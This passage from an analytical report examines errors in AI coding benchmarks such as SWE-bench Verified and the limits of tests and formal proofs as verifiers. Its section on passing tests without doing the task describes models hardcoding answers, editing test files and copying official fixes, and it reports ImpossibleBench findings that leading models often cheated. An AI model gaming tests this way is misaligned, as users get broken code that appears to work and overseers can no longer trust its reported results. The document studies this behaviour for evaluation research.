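### How many tasks are faulty

Epoch AI had earlier viewed the benchmark more favourably. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) called its error rate relatively low and put it between 5% and 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. Including tasks that only one or two submissions solved, at the same rate, raises the estimate to 10%.

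This estimate and the maintainers' verdict concern different errors, so they don't contradict each other. Brand and Denain looked for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests among tasks that agents had failed. Their sample would not have included tasks where wrong patches pass, and they warned that such patches might make scores too high.

Later audits also found more of the errors they looked for. About 16% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed even if every task outside OpenAI's audit is sound. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour not mentioned in the description. For example, one set of tests for the mathematics library SymPy covers three separate issues, but the agent sees only one of them.

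Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched the whole benchmark for overly strict tests. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the text of each issue and its tests, asked whether every reasonable correct repair would pass, and flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks classified using earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

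The method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged task, the goal is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters a huge year, but the test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0", which is not specified in the issue. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

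A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and reran 2,186 failed patches against them. Of these, 61% passed, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged.

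In the maintainers' review, by contrast, the tests rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. That sample is too small to rule out a much higher rate. The maintainers also rejected patches for poor style.

Weak tests raise a score and overly strict tests lower it, so correcting for both may partly cancel out. An average loss of 14.6 points and a gain of 7 to 12 would leave a net loss of about 3 to 8 points. But the errors affect different tasks and patches, and neither paper applied both corrections together.

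### Search results under stricter tests

Few studies have rescored search results with stricter tests. In Stroebl and colleagues' HumanEval+ experiment on small Python functions, some weak models could never match a strong one. For real software, the recalculation without flaky tasks addresses only one source of error.

The SWE-ABS results offer a possible test of whether these gains survive stricter scoring. The leading agent, TRAE, was designed to use extra computation at inference time, and it lost more points than any other agent in the top five. The table shows all five agents and the share of each one's passing patches that the stricter tests rejected.

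| Agent | Original score | Stricter score | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21% |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 16% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 20% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 17% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 19% |

TRAE's share is close to the 20% average for all 30 agents, so its patches were not unusually likely to be wrong. The agents also use different models, so to isolate the effect of search, researchers would have to score the same agent with and without it under both sets of tests.

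Stricter scoring could widen or narrow the gap between pass@1 and pass@k. For example, suppose 20% of attempts on each of two tasks are wrong but pass the original tests. Another 60% of attempts are correct on the first task, and none are on the second. If stricter tests reject the wrong attempts, the gap widens on the first task and disappears on the second.

| Task | Original tests, pass@1 | Original tests, pass@3 | Perfect tests, pass@1 | Perfect tests, pass@3 |
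|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often solved | 80% | 99% | 60% | 94% |
| Never solved | 20% | 49% | 0% | 0% |

On the first task, stricter scoring increases the gain from making three attempts from 19 points to 34, because the original tests had left little room for improvement. On the second, it eliminates a 29-point gain. An audit of single attempts can't show which kind of task is more common. Researchers could find out by running the stricter tests on all k patches from an existing experiment, which wouldn't require any new attempts.

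### Passing the tests without doing the task

Some false positives come from exploiting the tests rather than from honest mistakes. A program for `get_positive` could recognise the two example inputs and return stored answers, and an agent that can edit the test files could change the expected outputs. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this behaviour with coding tasks that can be passed only by exploiting the tests. A version of `get_positive` would be one such task if its description excluded zero but a test required it.

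The leading models of 2025 often cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass, although that study didn't distinguish cheating from subtle bugs. Search makes the problem worse because it discards attempts that fail without cheating and continues until one passes.

An agent can also find the official answer and copy it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Stricter tests wouldn't catch this, because the copied patch is correct, but the score still overstates how well the model would do on an issue nobody has fixed yet.

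Memorization can have the same effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. With several attempts, it would need to recall such a detail in only one of them.

### Proofs as verifiers

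Tests can miss bugs on inputs they don't include. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give the example of a program that is wrong on one input in 10,000. It will pass all of 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time.

A proof can cover every input. Someone first writes a formal specification, which states mathematically what the program must do. The model then writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. If the checker works properly, it never accepts a program that violates the specification. The precision ceiling is then 100%, so more attempts don't increase the risk of a false positive.

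This guarantee is only as good as the specification. A plausible specification for `get_positive` is "every number in the output is positive", which a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies. A better one would require the output to contain exactly the positive numbers from the input, in their original order. If the specification is too weak, a search may find a useless program and prove that it meets the specification, and a more careful proof checker wouldn't help.

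Experts also make mistakes when writing specifications. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found errors in 10% of one benchmark's expert-written specifications, and its own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. It proposes an automatic check that the specification allows only the output the program gives. For a function that returns the larger of a and b, the condition "the result is at least a" fails this check because it also allows many other results.

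The check can't detect when the program and specification are both based on a misunderstanding of the task, so Zeng and colleagues also translate the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. The check would also reject a specification that correctly allows several answers, such as any shortest route between two places.

Proofs are much harder for models to produce than programs that pass tests. Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 small Lean tasks from two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. Each model wrote one program per task. If the program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, then up to 50 to prove it wrong with a counterexample. The table shows the number of programs with each result.

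| Result | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Failed tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Didn't compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |

Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. If so, a search that submitted only proved programs would have rejected about three-quarters or more of the correct ones on Verina. More attempts might not help, since the models had already failed 50 times to prove each of these programs.

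These results understate what models can do now. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, and the experiment limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for a long proof. Zeng and colleagues' finding also understates current ability. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, solved none of their harder problems even with four attempts. The model had to write the specification as well as the program, and it had solved 76% of an earlier, easier set.

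Extending proofs to real software is harder still. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench projects, choosing the clearest from about twenty attempts. One bug was in a SymPy function that should list only rearrangements in which every item moves. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it accepted [1, 0] for the input [1, 0], although neither item had moved. The project's tests missed this error, but a short Lean specification ruled it out.

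The six specifications have a median length of 28 lines, and each covers only the property that the bug violated. For example, a function that rejects every rearrangement would satisfy the SymPy specification. The proofs also concern Lean versions of the code, so they don't apply to the original Python if the translation is wrong.
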